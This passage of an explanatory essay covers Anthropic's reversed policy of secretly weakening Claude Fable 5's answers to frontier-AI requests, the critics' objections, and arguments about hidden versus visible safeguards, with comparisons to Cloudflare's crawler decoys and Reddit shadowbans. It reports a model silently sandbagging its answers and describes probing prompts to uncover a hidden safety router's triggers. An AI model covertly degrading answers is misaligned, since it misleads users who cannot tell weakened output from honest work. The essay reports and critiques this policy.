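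The passage listed three ways of doing it. Anthropic could alter the prompt before the model read it. It could use steering vectors, which push the model's internal numbers in a chosen direction as it writes. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small set of numbers. In each case, Fable would still answer, so there would be no fallback to report.

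Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 of the million daily requests in the earlier example. It expected the affected requests to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and received all the weakened answers, at least 30% of their requests would be affected. AI developers probably send far more than average, which would lower the share, but the limits could still have been a regular problem for them.

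The company worried about helping other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break them.

Criticism began within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports some of it. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated.

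In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to openly restrict cybersecurity and biology requests, however frustrating the filters were. He asked why AI research didn't get a visible classifier too. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without him being told "categorically misaligned AI".

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the launch. It told reporters "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. From that week, flagged requests about frontier AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers would get a reason for each refusal. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It published a revised system card on 11 June, a day before the government order that took Fable offline.

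The restriction itself stayed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic also imposed it to keep Claude from helping foreign adversaries get more out of their own AI chips. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it entirely. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the restriction legitimate but hiding it a serious mistake. Lambert welcomed the change but said it didn't fully repair trust.

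### The case for secrecy, and the case against it

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that attackers can probe a safeguard they can see, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, so it could release the model quickly and make very few mistakes about honest users.

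That is an advantage for honest users, and the warning about false positives suggests that Anthropic expected to lose some of it. Suppose a hidden safeguard would give misleading answers to 10 honest requests a day, while a visible one would send 100 honest requests to a weaker model. The hidden safeguard does less harm overall only if a misleading answer is less than ten times as bad as a weaker answer that is labelled as such.

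Anthropic never applied hidden limits to cybersecurity, but if an AI service secretly gave an engineer a faulty test, the engineer could leave a hospital's servers open to attack.

Hiding a safeguard also makes users doubt many answers that it didn't weaken. Suppose Fable gets 10% of a researcher's hard questions wrong on its own, and a hidden safeguard spoils 5% of her requests. About a third of her bad answers would then come from the safeguard, and she couldn't tell which ones. Once researchers know the safeguard exists, even those it never affects have to wonder about every poor answer.

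Secrecy works best against attackers when an answer is hard to check. Someone who receives a broken exploit can discover the fault by running it. A company that asks how to organise a training run on thousands of chips might lose weeks before it suspected the advice. But so would an honest developer, who has less reason to be suspicious. A hostile company can send the same question to several models and compare the answers.

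It is also hard to keep this kind of switch secret. The Codex user who found GPT-5.2 in the logs soon learned to recognise the switch by feel. In September 2025, users discovered from data sent to their browsers that ChatGPT was moving some conversations to a separate safety model. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges to see what triggered the move. A plain request to condense the last reply stayed with the chosen model, but much the same request went to the safety model when it began with praise and a pet name for the chatbot. Two prompts from one pseudonymous user prove little about OpenAI's rules, but an attacker could use the same method to work out what triggers a hidden classifier.

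Anthropic published its policy for Fable in a 319-page system card. A rival with a research staff could read the card and start checking Fable's answers, but an ordinary customer was unlikely to read it all. The limits were therefore most hidden from the people Anthropic had the least reason to hide them from, although publishing them also let critics object within hours. If Anthropic had said nothing, the safeguard might have worked for longer, but the loss of trust when people found out would probably have been worse.

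Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that early prototypes of the hidden safeguards also caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, along with apparent distress. The version Anthropic launched didn't increase apparent distress.

### Decoys for crawlers

Some defenders hide their response so that hostile users don't realize they've been detected. In March 2025, Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, introduced AI Labyrinth for site owners who don't want AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) copying their pages. Some crawlers ignore a site's request to stay away. Cloudflare explained in *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) that blocking a crawler alerts its operator, who then changes tactics. Labyrinth instead adds links to a series of AI-written decoy pages, where the crawler wastes time and computing power.

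The decoys also help Cloudflare detect bots. Human visitors can't see the links, and Cloudflare reasoned that no real person would follow four in a row through irrelevant text. A visitor that does is almost certainly a bot, and Cloudflare can use what it learns to recognise that bot elsewhere.

The announcement gave no figures for how many crawlers followed the decoy links or how much less real content they took. An operator who knows about the method can program a crawler to skip hidden links or to leave when the pages stop being relevant. The method seems better suited to detecting bots than to deterring them, because detection needs only some bots to follow the links.

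Labyrinth avoids most of the objections to Fable's hidden limits because its decoys are where honest visitors don't go. Cloudflare also filled them with real scientific facts so that a crawler that collected them wouldn't spread falsehoods. An AI company has no such place to put a decoy, because the engineer and the attacker type their requests into the same box. Any false answer meant for the attacker could reach the engineer. A request containing a known jailbreak word for word might be an exception, but security researchers send those too.

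Reddit made a similar distinction between people and bots. It had long used shadowbans, which hide a user's posts from everyone else while the user sees nothing unusual. In 2015 it introduced open suspensions to replace shadowbans for most real people, but kept shadowbans for spammers. A shadowban may leave a spam program posting to nobody for months, but a real person would waste those months of effort without learning which rule to follow.

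### How companies word their notices

An older OpenAI notice read "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which sounds like a finding about the user. The version introduced with GPT-5.6 reads "This request requires additional safety checks", which refers to one request and leaves the outcome open. If the request fails the check, the user sees only "This content can't be shown".

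OpenAI explains on its help page that such a notice doesn't by itself mean the company has found a violation. That is accurate, given how many flags are false, but the short notices don't include this explanation, so a worried user has to look for it.

On the same page, OpenAI advises people whose answers it has blocked to narrow the request, concentrate on a defensive outcome and leave out unnecessary exploit details. This would help someone who had pasted in more than she needed, but not the hospital engineer, who needs the exploit. An attacker can read the advice too, though OpenAI adds that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed.

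Anthropic's fallback notices are more specific, and the company promises that "All fallbacks are transparent". An attacker who sees one can tell that a classifier caught him. But for the engineer, the name of the model that answered is probably more useful than a longer explanation of the policy.

Notices about accounts carry a more serious accusation. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says the company warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules. For developers, a warning depends on the activity of their whole account, so it may concern something one of their customers did. If Anthropic pauses an organisation for "unusual activity", members whose own accounts are in good standing see a notice of the pause when they log in, with a button to request a review. The engineer would at least know that Anthropic had paused the hospital's account and not hers.

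OpenAI similarly separates warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures. It says that a warning doesn't by itself restrict an account, and that discussing a sensitive topic doesn't by itself mean permanent closure. These distinctions matter because a user who mistakes a warning for a ban may leave when she only needed to change how she uses the service, or appeal when there is no restriction to lift.

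Fear of suspension can affect people who never receive a notice. In *False positives and third-party abuse in ChatGPT/Codex enforcement*, a user of OpenAI's products describes avoiding new devices and worrying about reaching ordinary usage limits, in case either looked suspicious. The user worried more about losing years of conversations and notes. The post is one person's opinion and has no data on how common this is. The user accepts that OpenAI can't publish every sign it looks for, because abusers would adapt. The user asks for a warning or a temporary limit before a permanent ban, and for a way to export one's work after a ban.

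The post also warns that honest users who find official accounts too unpredictable may turn to resellers. Those who do would give up their privacy, and the reseller might mix their requests with those of companies copying the model.
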